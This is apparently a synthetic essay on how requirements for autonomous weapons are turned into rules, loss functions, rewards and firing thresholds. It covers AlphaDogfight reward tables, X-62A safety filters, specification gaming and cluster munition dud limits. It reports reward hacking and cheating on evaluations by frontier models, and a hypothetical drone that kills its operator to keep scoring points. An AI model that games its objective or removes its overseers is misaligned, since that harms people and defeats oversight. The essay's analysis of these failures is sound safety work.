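The depot gun and the ship's gun are both defensive, stay in one place and have a fixed list of targets. Stop Killer Robots describes older autonomous weapons in much the same way, but adds that their human operators were usually beside them. But the depot gun's operator may be at another depot, and there is a village near the gun. The depot gun would therefore need rules about birds, toys and passers-by, which the ship's rules could largely omit because its gun was surrounded by sea.

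## How does a written requirement become something software pursues?

An engineer who receives the depot gun's contract has to give the software a way to rank its possible next actions. The oldest method is to write the ranking as rules. Engineers later began training software on labelled examples, and then by trial and error in a simulator, using a numerical reward. With any method, someone has to make choices that the contract left open, and some methods make those choices much easier for an outsider to find.

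### Rules written by hand

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020, a contest in which eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in guns-only duels. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that the organisers supplied, several of which followed hand-written rules. One flew at full speed straight towards any target more than ten miles away and within 60 degrees. A more elaborate program recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. For instance, it could brake sharply to make an opponent closing in from behind overshoot.

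The programmer translates the requirement here, and the code records how. A reviewer can ask who chose the 60-degree figure and check what the program does at 61. In the simpler programs, the organisers tuned the command for each case by hand until it performed acceptably.

The depot gun's contract requires it to detect 95% of approaches but doesn't specify which of two drones to shoot first. A programmer would probably write "nearest first", and an enemy who worked this out could send a cheap decoy ahead of the drone carrying the explosives. Middleton's jamming vehicle didn't have this gap because the requirement included its priority table.

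### Labels for recognisers

Rules work badly for telling a drone from a gull in a camera image, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a gull. Engineers instead collect thousands of images, pay people to label them and train a neural network to reproduce the labels.

A loss function is a formula that scores the network's mistakes. A common one is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the image shows a drone and the network gives "drone" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the images, so the network learns to agree with the people who labelled them.

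A vendor's data team may write the labelling instructions without consulting anyone in the army, even though those instructions help determine what the network learns to find. The sponsor wanted protection from threats, but if the instructions are to "draw a box around every drone", the labellers will also mark a child's toy drone, and the network will learn to find it. The labellers could hardly do better, since a photograph seldom shows who is flying the drone or why.

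The loss function also sets how much one kind of mistake counts relative to another. In its plain form, it penalizes labelling a drone as a bird as much as labelling a bird as a drone. If only 100 of 10,000 training images show drones, a network that called everything a bird would be right 99% of the time, so engineers often give the rarer class more weight. If they make each missed drone count ten times as much, they have decided that one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, perhaps only because they had few drone pictures. They adjust this balance again after training when they set the decision threshold.

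The images, instructions and weights are all recorded. But a reviewer would have to look through a great many images to learn what "drone" had come to mean, and the buyer may have no right to see them if the performance specification leaves the method to the contractor.

### What a reward tells a learner

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a number after each one. It gradually learns a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each situation, that brings in as much reward as possible. If *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

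*J* = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers usually build the reward by adding up several terms, each with its own weight. The air-combat simulator in *BVR Sim* (2026) has terms for distance, altitude, missile launches, survival and victory, among others. A user can switch off a term by setting its weight to zero, and can log how much each term contributed. A complete record of such a reward might fit on one page, which is far easier to inspect than a set of labelled images. But a reviewer can't tell from that page what the policy will do, because that depends on what the program learns during training.

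### "Shall not" as a price

A requirement might read "the aircraft shall not come within 500 feet of another aircraft". This is a prohibition, but an engineer may code it as a penalty, which other rewards can outweigh. If a kill is worth 10 points and breaking the safety distance raises the probability of a kill by 0.3, breaking it adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points to the expected reward. A policy that maximises reward will therefore break the rule whenever the expected penalty is below 3 points.

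The penalty has to be calculated as an expected value because the simulator may not catch every breach. If it catches half of them, a penalty of 5 averages only 2.5 per breach, and the program will breach the rule anyway. The penalty needed also depends on numbers that seem unrelated to safety. If another engineer raises the value of a kill to 20 because the aircraft is too cautious, the breach becomes worth 6. A penalty of 5 that used to be adequate will then fail, even though the safety rule hasn't changed.

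An enormous penalty creates another problem. If even a careful approach carries a 1% risk of an accidental breach, a penalty of 1,000 subtracts 10 points on average. That cancels the reward for a certain kill, so the program learns to avoid combat. Engineers therefore tend to look for a workable penalty by trial and error. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) treats the safe separation of aircraft as one term in a weighted sum, and the researchers found the weights by testing a range of settings.

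Published air-combat rewards assign point values to many outcomes and behaviors. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) gives 200 points for shooting down an enemy and subtracts 200 for being shot down, while two penalties for unsafe low flight each range from 0 to −1. If the simulator applies both penalties in full at every step, one kill offsets 100 steps of unsafe low flight. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and subtracts 1,000 for defeat, with further terms for tactical advantage and for avoiding missiles.

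Technical terms can mislead a buyer about how software treats a requirement. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes "constraints" on where a drone may fly and how long it may remain under attack, but breaking them only subtracts a penalty from the drone's reward. An official who read "constraint" in a design report would probably expect a limit that the aircraft could not cross.

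### Limits that are not for sale

Engineers can also make a safety rule a constraint separate from the reward. They define a measure, *C*, such as the expected number of breaches per flight, and look for the policy with the highest *J* among those that keep *C* within a limit *d*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a way to treat safety as a design requirement rather than an optional penalty.

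One common technique maximises *J* − μ(*C* − *d*). Here μ is also a penalty for each breach, but the training program raises it for as long as the number of breaches exceeds the limit *d*. In the example above, μ would climb past 3, and if somebody doubled the value of a kill, it would climb past 6. The engineer has to choose only how many breaches to allow, a question that a commander could understand and answer.

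A limit on the average still permits some breaches. If *d* is one breach per thousand flights, a policy can nearly hit somebody once in a thousand flights and still comply. A stricter limit applies in every situation, and engineers can enforce it by removing forbidden actions from the program's choices. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) did this for a simulated hypersonic aircraft. In the run it presents, the aircraft started outside its preferred range of flight conditions and returned to it without breaking the hard limits on heat, speed or load.

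### The rewards behind a dogfight

The AlphaDogfight simulator scored the programs on damage. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, and did more damage at closer range. An aircraft that flew below 1,000 feet lost. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, trained its entry. A program at the start of training would hardly ever get an opponent into the cone and would learn almost nothing from the official score, so the engineers added their own terms to the score used in training.

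They trained three policies with different rewards, and then a selector that chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to get into the "control zone" behind the opponent, and the other two were shooters. These are the approximate points for each step of the simulation:

| Situation | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad position relative to the opponent | −1 to +1 | None | None |
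| Nose pointing away from the opponent | Part of the position term | Down to −1 | Down to −1 |
| Closing on the opponent from behind | +1 for every 500 feet a second | None | None |
| Opponent in its sights | Up to +3 | Up to +3 or nearly +4 | Up to +5 |
| In the opponent's sights | Down to −3 | Down to −3 or nearly −4 | Down to −5 |
| Flying below about 1,300 feet | Down to −4 | Down to −4 | Down to −4 |
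| Too close behind the opponent | Down to −2 | None | None |

The engineers took advice from fighter pilots. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few recorded fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied with the behaviour. This was probably sensible, but it meant that a handful of people decided what counted as good flying by looking at examples.

As the table shows, the shooters get no reward for being behind the opponent, and Pope and colleagues note that they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Even the control-zone policy loses points for being too close only when it is behind the opponent, because the engineers wanted to stop it overshooting. None of the rewards penalizes a head-on near miss.

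The selector could also gain points while flying too low. With the opponent in its sights, it might gain 5 points a step and lose 4 for altitude, so its score still rose as long as it stayed above 1,000 feet, the altitude at which it would lose the fight. The penalty seems to have worked anyway, since the version Lockheed Martin entered lost none of its 300 evaluation fights by descending to that limit.

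Choosing the discount factor, γ, also requires a judgement about how much later rewards should count. The three policies acted 50 times a second with γ at 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away counted for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its value. A requirement is unlikely to state how much weight a pilot should give to events ten seconds ahead, but for these policies a single setting in the training program determined it.

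The published formulas also appear to contain errors. As printed, two minus signs cancel out, so the agent would earn points for being in its opponent's sights, and the penalty for being too close applies beyond 800 feet instead of within it. The trained agent was good at evading, so the code was presumably correct. But a safety reviewer who had only the paper would be checking a different reward from the one used in training.

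The team trained one selector on the two gunsight terms alone, which is close to using only the buyer's own score. Over 300 fights it won 91 more than it lost. Two later selectors used the same three policies but also had the terms for aim and altitude, and they finished 119 and 126 ahead. The team had also changed the mix of starting positions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the added terms alone, but it suggests why engineers add terms that no customer requested. DeMay and colleagues warn that such additions are prone to encouraging behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game".

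### The shots that human pilots may not practise

Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its program then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success largely to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

American pilots are not allowed to practise those attacks. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander explains that training rules prohibit gunshots from the forward quarter because two aircraft pointing at each other may collide, so pilots don't develop the habit. A head-on pass offers about three seconds for a shot, during which a human also has to avoid the other aircraft. By the commander's count, Heron's program had 15 valid gun shots over the five fights and the pilot had none.

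The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, requires attackers to stop any gun attack from roughly the front (an aspect angle above 135 degrees) once they are within 9,000 feet. The contest's guns worked only out to 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot that scored would have broken this rule. The manual also requires most fighters to stay 500 feet apart and sets a floor of 5,000 feet for unrestricted manoeuvres, compared with 1,000 feet in the contest. This edition is later than the contest, but the commander describes the same ban on frontal gunshots and the same usual floor.

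The program had not necessarily learned something wrong. The rules exist to keep pilots safe in practice, and in wartime an air force might want Heron's tactic. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* tells pilots to keep a 500-foot bubble around their aircraft in training, but adds that in the real world they must consider the adversary, for instance one who can shoot from the front. Whether the tactic counts as specification gaming depends on whether DARPA wanted the best possible gunner, which is all the score measured, or a wingman that people could safely train beside.

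### Putting the rules into a real aircraft

DARPA moved from simulators to the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. According to Defense News (2024), the agents that had beaten human pilots in simulation had not yet learned the training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from damaging the jet. DARPA (2023) reports that three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew their own algorithms on the aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if necessary.

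The programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the X-62A and a manned F-16 came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents had trained by running "billions" of simulations under various rules of engagement.

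Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that DARPA found no violations of the training rules in the September 2023 dogfights, and Edwards Air Force Base adds that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI. The AI was evidently able to learn the rules. But the programme manager would not disclose who won, citing classification, so the public can't tell how much the rules reduced the AI's fighting ability. The clean record might come from heavy penalties in training, software that blocked forbidden manoeuvres, or both, and these could behave differently in situations the flights didn't cover.

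Adding a forgotten rule to the reward late in development can take a long time. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, says that training for the programme could take years and that teams preparing for flight had to work with a fixed task and training method. The rule may then stay out of the reward because there is no time to train again.

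One alternative is to leave the trained program as it is and supervise it. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that enforced limits on the X-62A's altitude, acceleration and location. Engineers give the filter a model of the aircraft, a formula that is positive when the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. The filter continually calculates whether the backup manoeuvre would keep the aircraft safe. It passes on the pilot's commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from a limit, and blends in more of the backup manoeuvre as the margin shrinks.

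In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced every limit, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier applied a related filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

A filter of this sort stays close to the written requirement because it turns "not below 5,000 feet" into a mathematical constraint that holds however much reward the system would gain by breaking it. The ban on frontal gun attacks could be written the same way, since angle and range are both measurable, and a commander could switch that constraint off in wartime. "Do not fire at a toy" is harder because the filter would need a recogniser to identify toys, and would repeat any mistake in the labels.

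### When the score and the purpose part

Before the X-62A flew, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) had found similar faults in civilian rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, they devised eight simple checks and found flaws in nearly all the published reward functions for self-driving cars that they examined. One check is to calculate how likely a crash would have to be before the reward favoured leaving the car parked. If a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 10 and parking earns nothing, the reward favours driving even when 49 trips in 100 end in a crash. A designer could easily create such a reward by choosing two round numbers, though nobody would write that crash rate into a requirement.

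*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents of varying ability on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger neural networks learned to keep cars from merging, so traffic on the motorway stayed fast while other drivers waited on the ramp. A weapons buyer can therefore count on a better learning program to improve a weapon only if the reward is right.

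Specification gaming remains common in the most advanced models. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. The institute warns that a model which pursues a goal by unintended or unauthorised means may also cause harm once deployed, particularly where the stakes are high.

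The best-known military example is hypothetical. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In PolitiFact's account, a human had the final say, and the drone attacked its operator because it lost points to "no-go" decisions. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower instead. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and was describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, he also said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

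As a thought experiment, the story fairly illustrates that each penalty closes off one route to the reward and leaves the others open. But the drone gains by silencing its operator only if silence counts as permission to fire, which is an unstated design choice. If the software required a positive "go" for each strike, killing the operator would end the drone's chances of scoring.

### Points for people

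Ukraine has applied a hand-set score to soldiers through Army of Drones Bonus, informally called e-points, which its Ministry of Digital Transformation launched in late 2024. Kabachynskyi explains in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* that a unit earns points by destroying a Russian target with a drone and submitting video proof, and can exchange the points for new drones. In 2025 UNITED24 Media reported that more than 400 units were taking part, around 95% of those that operate drones.

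Officials later raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Politico* report, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said the change doubled the number of enemies killed in one month. He also said units were killing so quickly that Ukraine could not deliver new drones in time.

His figure has no comparison group. The weather, the supply of drones or the number of Russian attacks may also have changed that month, and since only filmed strikes earn points, some units may have begun to film strikes they were already carrying out. Still, the change is in the direction we would expect if the units were responding to the rewards, even though their members already had orders, training and strong reasons of their own to fight.

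Video also limits what the score can take into account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one submission in which a Russian soldier throws his hands above his head and begins to run before the picture cuts out. A second drone then films his body. A reviewer can confirm from the clips that he died, but would struggle to tell whether he was trying to surrender.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has extended its points scheme to snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation, and hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports a plan to adjust points by strike range. If distant strikes earn more, a unit may have to choose between a high-scoring target far behind the front and a low-scoring one that threatens the next trench. Its commander can forgo the points to protect the trench, but a drone trained on the same points table would do so only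 if its engineers had also given the trench a value.

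## What does a numerical threshold say about whose losses count?

Anyone can read Ukraine's points table and disagree with the value it gives an infantryman. The depot gun's requirement also weighs losses, but its only figure, 95% detection, looks like a measure of quality. With a given sensor, a gun that catches more drones also fires at more birds and toys. When the army decided how many drones the gun could miss, it therefore also decided how many wrongful attacks to accept, even if nobody mentioned them.

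Suppose 1,000 objects fly towards the depot in a season, and 20 of them are attacking drones. The gun detects 95% of the drones and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. It then engages 19 drones and 49 harmless objects, so 72% of the things it engages are not targets. Harmless objects outnumber drones by 49 to one, so even a 5% false-alarm rate leads to more mistaken engagements than correct ones. The army would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to bring mistakes down to a tenth of all engagements.

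In a mass attack where 500 of the 1,000 objects were drones, the same gun would engage 475 drones and 25 other objects, so only 5% of its engagements would be mistakes. To work out how often the gun will be wrong when it fires, a buyer needs to know both error rates and what share of the objects flying past it are drones.

### The price inside a cut-off

Suppose *T* targets and *N* non-targets pass the gun, and a particular sensor reading turns up in a fraction *a* of the targets and a fraction *b* of the non-targets. The likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, is then how many times more often the reading occurs among targets. Let *M* be the cost of missing a target and *W* the cost of a wrongful attack. If the gun holds its fire whenever it gets this reading, it misses *aT* targets, at a cost of *aTM*. If it always fires, it wrongly attacks *bN* objects, at a cost of *bNW*. Firing costs less when *aTM*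 is greater than *bNW*, so the gun should attack when

*a*/*b* > (*W*/*M*) × (*N*/*T*)

A commander who could say how bad each error is could use this rule to calculate the decision threshold. Engineers are more likely to pick a threshold that passes the test, but the rule can also be used in reverse, to find how bad one error would have to be relative to the other to justify their choice. At the depot, *N*/*T* is 49. If the gun fires at any likelihood ratio above 10, then *W*/*M* is 10/49, or about a fifth, so the gun behaves as if missing a drone were about five times as bad as attacking something harmless.

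Perhaps nobody believed that, but it may be defensible. A drone that gets through could kill several soldiers, while most wrongful attacks would only kill a gull. But *W* is an average over everything the gun might wrongly attack. If 48 of the 49 targets are gulls and the other is a toy drone with a child under it, the average loss may look low even though the village cares mostly about the child.

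The weight that a cut-off implies for a wrongful attack, relative to a miss, also changes when the gun moves. In the mass attack, *N*/*T* is 1, so the same cut-off of 10 implies that a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a miss. An army could move the gun from a front line to a village without changing the software, and the implied weight on a wrongful attack would then be 49 times lower.

How much a detection requirement constrains the cut-off depends on the sensor. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) model a sensor that detects a fraction *d* of targets as having a false-alarm rate of *d* / ((1 − *c*)*d* + *c*), where a higher *c* means a better sensor. A sensor with 95% detection and 5% false alarms has a *c* of 361. The table applies this formula to the depot's 20 drones and 980 other objects.

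| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Drones engaged | Wrongful attacks | Wrongful attacks that the setting treats as equal to one missed drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.5% | 12.7 | 5 | 1 |
| 84% | 1.4% | 16.7 | 14 | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 49 | 49 |
| 99% | 22% | 19.8 | 211 | About 840 |

If the army considered the two mistakes equally bad, its best setting would detect only 63% of drones, and the gun would fail its contract. The depot requirement had a minimum of 95% and a goal of 99%, and an official would naturally see 99% as an improvement. On this curve, moving from 95% to 99% stops less than one extra drone and adds 162 wrongful attacks. A real sensor will have a different curve, and a better sensor can reduce both kinds of error, but with any imperfect sensor somebody has to choose a point on the curve.

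### Munitions that search alone

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology studied this choice in the early 2000s for wide area search munitions, small airborne weapons that search an area for a target and destroy themselves when they attack. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, defines a false target as anything that could fool the recogniser, for instance because its size and shape are similar to a real target's. The false target attack rate is the number of such objects per square kilometre multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks one it meets. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most critical factor in a munition's success.

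In one of Jacques's examples, two munitions search along the same path for a single target. When the false attack rate rises from 0.005 to 0.05 per square kilometre, their calculated chance of success falls from about 75% to 21%. The munitions fail because they have already blown themselves up on something else. The calculation contains no other penalty for a false attack, so hitting a bus counts the same as hitting a boulder. Jacques does suggest giving different kinds of non-target their own entries, which would let analysts estimate the expected harm to civilian vehicles.

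The rate of false attacks depends on the place as well as the munition. Jacques expects far fewer when a munition is searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than when it is searching for a command van near a motorway junction. A contractor would therefore learn very little from a specification that gave one permitted rate without naming the terrain.

Kish and colleagues require the munition to maximise its chance of attacking a target while keeping its chance of attacking a false target below a cap. They say this cap is crucial to making autonomous operation acceptable to the people who would use the weapon. In their first example, the munition looks for one target among an average of 25 false ones, with a sensor whose *c* is 100. With no cap, a munition at the best fixed setting attacks the target 53.5% of the time and a false target 31.8% of the time. With a cap of 20%, it attacks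 the target 48.3% of the time. For every hundred munitions, the cap therefore prevents about twelve attacks on false targets, along with about five on real ones.

A buyer who instead demanded 95% detection would do badly by any standard. At that figure, the formulas give a munition that attacks the target only 23% of the time and a false target 77% of the time. It would recognise nearly every target it reached, but it would usually attack a false target before reaching a real one.

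Up to a point, bystanders and the army both benefit from a more cautious munition, but their interests diverge near the end of the flight. Kish and colleagues also let the setting vary during the flight, and find that without a cap the best plan is to loosen it steadily until, near the end, the munition attacks whatever it meets. This "go for broke" tactic, as they call it, makes sense if a false attack wastes only the munition, since a munition about to run out of search area is no longer worth saving. The last minutes are the most dangerous for anyone on the ground who resembles a target, and the cap is the only term in the problem that protects them.

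A cap can also seem to reduce a munition's effectiveness more than it has to. In another example, the army roughly knows where the target is, and the munition spirals outwards from that point. With one fixed setting, a cap of 20% reduces the chance of attacking the target from 61.5% to 5.7%, and a commander shown those figures would probably drop the cap. But if the munition can stop attacking once it is far from the target's likely position, it regains much of the lost chance of attacking the target.

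Jacques found something similar when he required a second munition to confirm a target before either attacked. Simulated success rose from 20% to 49% when there were many false targets, but fell slightly, from 72% to 70%, when there were few, because the munitions sometimes failed to agree on a real target. He assumed that the two munitions made their mistakes independently, which makes confirmation look more reliable than it is. In his example with three kinds of non-target, a munition has a 10% chance of falsely reporting an object, but a 14.5% chance if another munition has already falsely reported it.

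In this research the cap is a number "set by the designer or mission planner". A designer sets it once, before anyone has chosen where the system will be used, while a planner may know that there is a village in the search area. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, plotted how performance changes with the cap so that decision makers could see the full trade-off, whether they were designing a new system or operating an existing one.

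### One per cent

The United States has argued for a quarter century about a simpler number, the share of cluster bomblets that may fail to explode. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Those that fail, called duds, can kill people years later. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), the research project Cluster Munition Monitor has recorded more than 24,800 deaths and injuries since the 1960s, three-quarters of them from unexploded remnants. Cluster munitions don't select targets, but their history shows what can happen to a numerical limit that protects people outside the army.

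A gunner and a farmer have different reasons to care how reliably bomblets explode. If the share that work rises from 95% to 99%, the gunner gets about 4% more explosions, which hardly justifies a new fuze, but the farmer finds one dud where there would have been five.

Early requirements largely reflected the gunner's point of view. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, describes an Army limit of 5% duds for artillery bomblets. The Army had the same figure as a goal, but not as a firm requirement, for the bomblets in its M26 rockets. About 97% of the artillery bomblets worked in acceptance tests, but the Army ran those tests at roughly room temperature and kept no data on how many failed in the 1991 Gulf War. The auditors were concerned about the danger to American soldiers crossing the battlefield.

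An M26 rocket holds 644 bomblets, so a launcher's full load of twelve rockets scatters 7,728, as Missilery.info's *Unguided M26 rocket projectile* confirms. The Pentagon told Congress in 2000 that 16% of these bomblets failed. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Questions and Answers* (2006) puts the failure rate as high as 23% in test conditions.

| Dud rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from one launcher load |
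|---|---|---|
| 1% | The later US limit | 77 |
| 5% | The Army's goal for the rocket | 386 |
| 16% | The Pentagon's report to Congress | 1,236 |
| 23% | The highest rate in tests | 1,777 |

Two American artillery units alone fired 1,014 of these rockets in Iraq in 2003. At 16%, they would have left more than 100,000 duds.

In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that at least 99% of bomblets in new weapons must work. As Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* explains, the order covered bomblets that reached full production from fiscal year 2005, exempted everything already in the stockpile, and allowed waivers. It restricted what the Pentagon bought, so the army could still fire the old rockets. A stricter policy in 2008 limited troops after 2018 to using cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and nobody could waive the rule.

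The 1% limit on bomblet failures affected which weapons the military bought. Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) records that in December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead because up to 5% of its bomblets failed, while the Air Force acquired two weapons that met the limit. Congress also wrote 1% into the law on sales and transfers to other countries, and required weapons to meet it "across the range of intended operational environments". That wording matters because manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists frequently reported 10% to 30%. Bomblets fail more often when they land in mud or catch in trees. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Common Dreams' *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US* (2008), thought that 1% might be achievable in a perfect laboratory but that field rates were invariably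 higher than manufacturers and government scientists claimed.

In November 2017, the Pentagon reversed the policy thirteen months before it was due to take full effect. Commanders could keep the old weapons until enough replacements arrived, with no date set, and could use them in extreme situations. Newly purchased weapons still had to meet the 1% limit or have advanced features to reduce the danger from duds.

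The Pentagon also based its argument on losses. Officials cited a possible war with North Korea, in which American troops might face massed forces without cluster munitions, and argued that several ordinary shells could harm civilians more than one cluster shell. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, said that keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap". This is a serious argument for a temporary exception but a weaker one for an exception with no end date, since the services had already had nine years to find replacements and the new policy removed the pressure to finish.

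In July 2023 the United States began sending older cluster shells to Ukraine, which had asked for them. The president used a power in foreign aid law to waive the restrictions on their transfer. Ukraine's government would have to deal with the duds on its own land, but it also faced the losses from running short of ammunition. It was therefore better placed to weigh those harms than an army firing into another country, though Ukrainian farmers may have weighed them differently from the generals.

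In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new artillery shell, the XM1208. The Intercept reports that the shell is designed to keep duds below 1%, and the Army says it has passed all its tests and complies with Pentagon policy. Critics doubt that the rate will hold in combat. The maker of Israel's earlier M85 bomblet advertised fewer than 0.1% "hazardous duds", but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10% had failed to explode. Some of the difference may be because the maker left out duds it considered safe, though people who find a dud can't tell whether it is hazardous.

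The limit also applies only to the dud rate. An XM1208 shell carries nine bomblets, so even at 10% it would leave an average of less than one dud, while an M26 rocket that met the 1% limit would leave about six. Per munition, the new shell is a large improvement even if the critics are right about its reliability. But the total number of duds depends on how many shells an army fires, and Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reports that the Army wants American factories to be able to make at least 30,000 a year. Firing 30,000 shells would release 270,000 bomblets and leave 2,700 duds at 1% or 27,000 at 10%.

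### Ninety per cent of whom?

A reported accuracy figure from Gaza shows why it matters what a percentage measures. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described in *+972 Magazine* an Israeli military system called Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army authorised broad use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. They also said it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

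The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. Even in Abraham's account, Lavender recommended people as targets and did not attack anyone, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But his sources said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. If so, the 90% figure largely served as an acceptance criterion for the whole process.

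If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million people, so Lavender would have wrongly marked fewer than 0.2% of them. An official could correctly describe the same result as 90% accuracy, a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, or 3,700 people wrongly listed for possible attack, and each description would probably get a different reaction.

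The reported check also did not test the army's definition of a Hamas operative. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as an operative, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. A checker using the broad definition could mark a police officer as a correct result. The 90% figure covered only the people on the list, not the relatives and neighbours who might be in the building, whose deaths the army would have to weigh separately under the law of proportionality.

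### The case for writing the number down

A gun that fires at some readings and not at others implies a trade-off between wrongful deaths and missed drones, whether or not anyone calculates it, and so does a guard with a rifle. Some people will find it repugnant to state how many missed drones would be as bad as one wrongful death, but an explicit number at least gives outsiders something to dispute. In their *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase*, Jacobs and Houlahan, two members of Congress, ask what dud rate the Pentagon expects from the XM1208 and under what conditions it tested the shell. They could hardly have asked such a precise question about a requirement for "acceptable reliability". Welch (2026), in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, a speech for the Senate record, similarly cites the 1% transfer law as an important step and calls on the United States to join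 the treaty that bans these weapons.

A number also makes it possible to compare the gun with people. Suppose the depot's guards, firing by eye at night, stop 60% of drones and shoot at 8% of everything else. Over the same 1,000 objects, they would stop 12 drones and make 78 wrongful attacks. The gun would stop 19 drones and make 49 wrongful attacks, which is better for both the soldiers and the village. Rejecting the gun because 72% of its engagements are mistakes would leave the depot with guards who are mistaken in 87% of theirs.

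This defence requires a human error rate measured in the same place and conditions, which armies seldom have. It also assumes that the machine will do only as much shooting as the guards did. Guards get tired and are limited in number, but an army could put guns at ten depots and leave them on all night. If each gun encountered as many harmless objects as the guards at one depot did, the ten guns would make 490 wrongful attacks compared with the guards' 78, even though each gun had a lower error rate than the guards.

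## What went wrong in the specification of the Patriot missile system?

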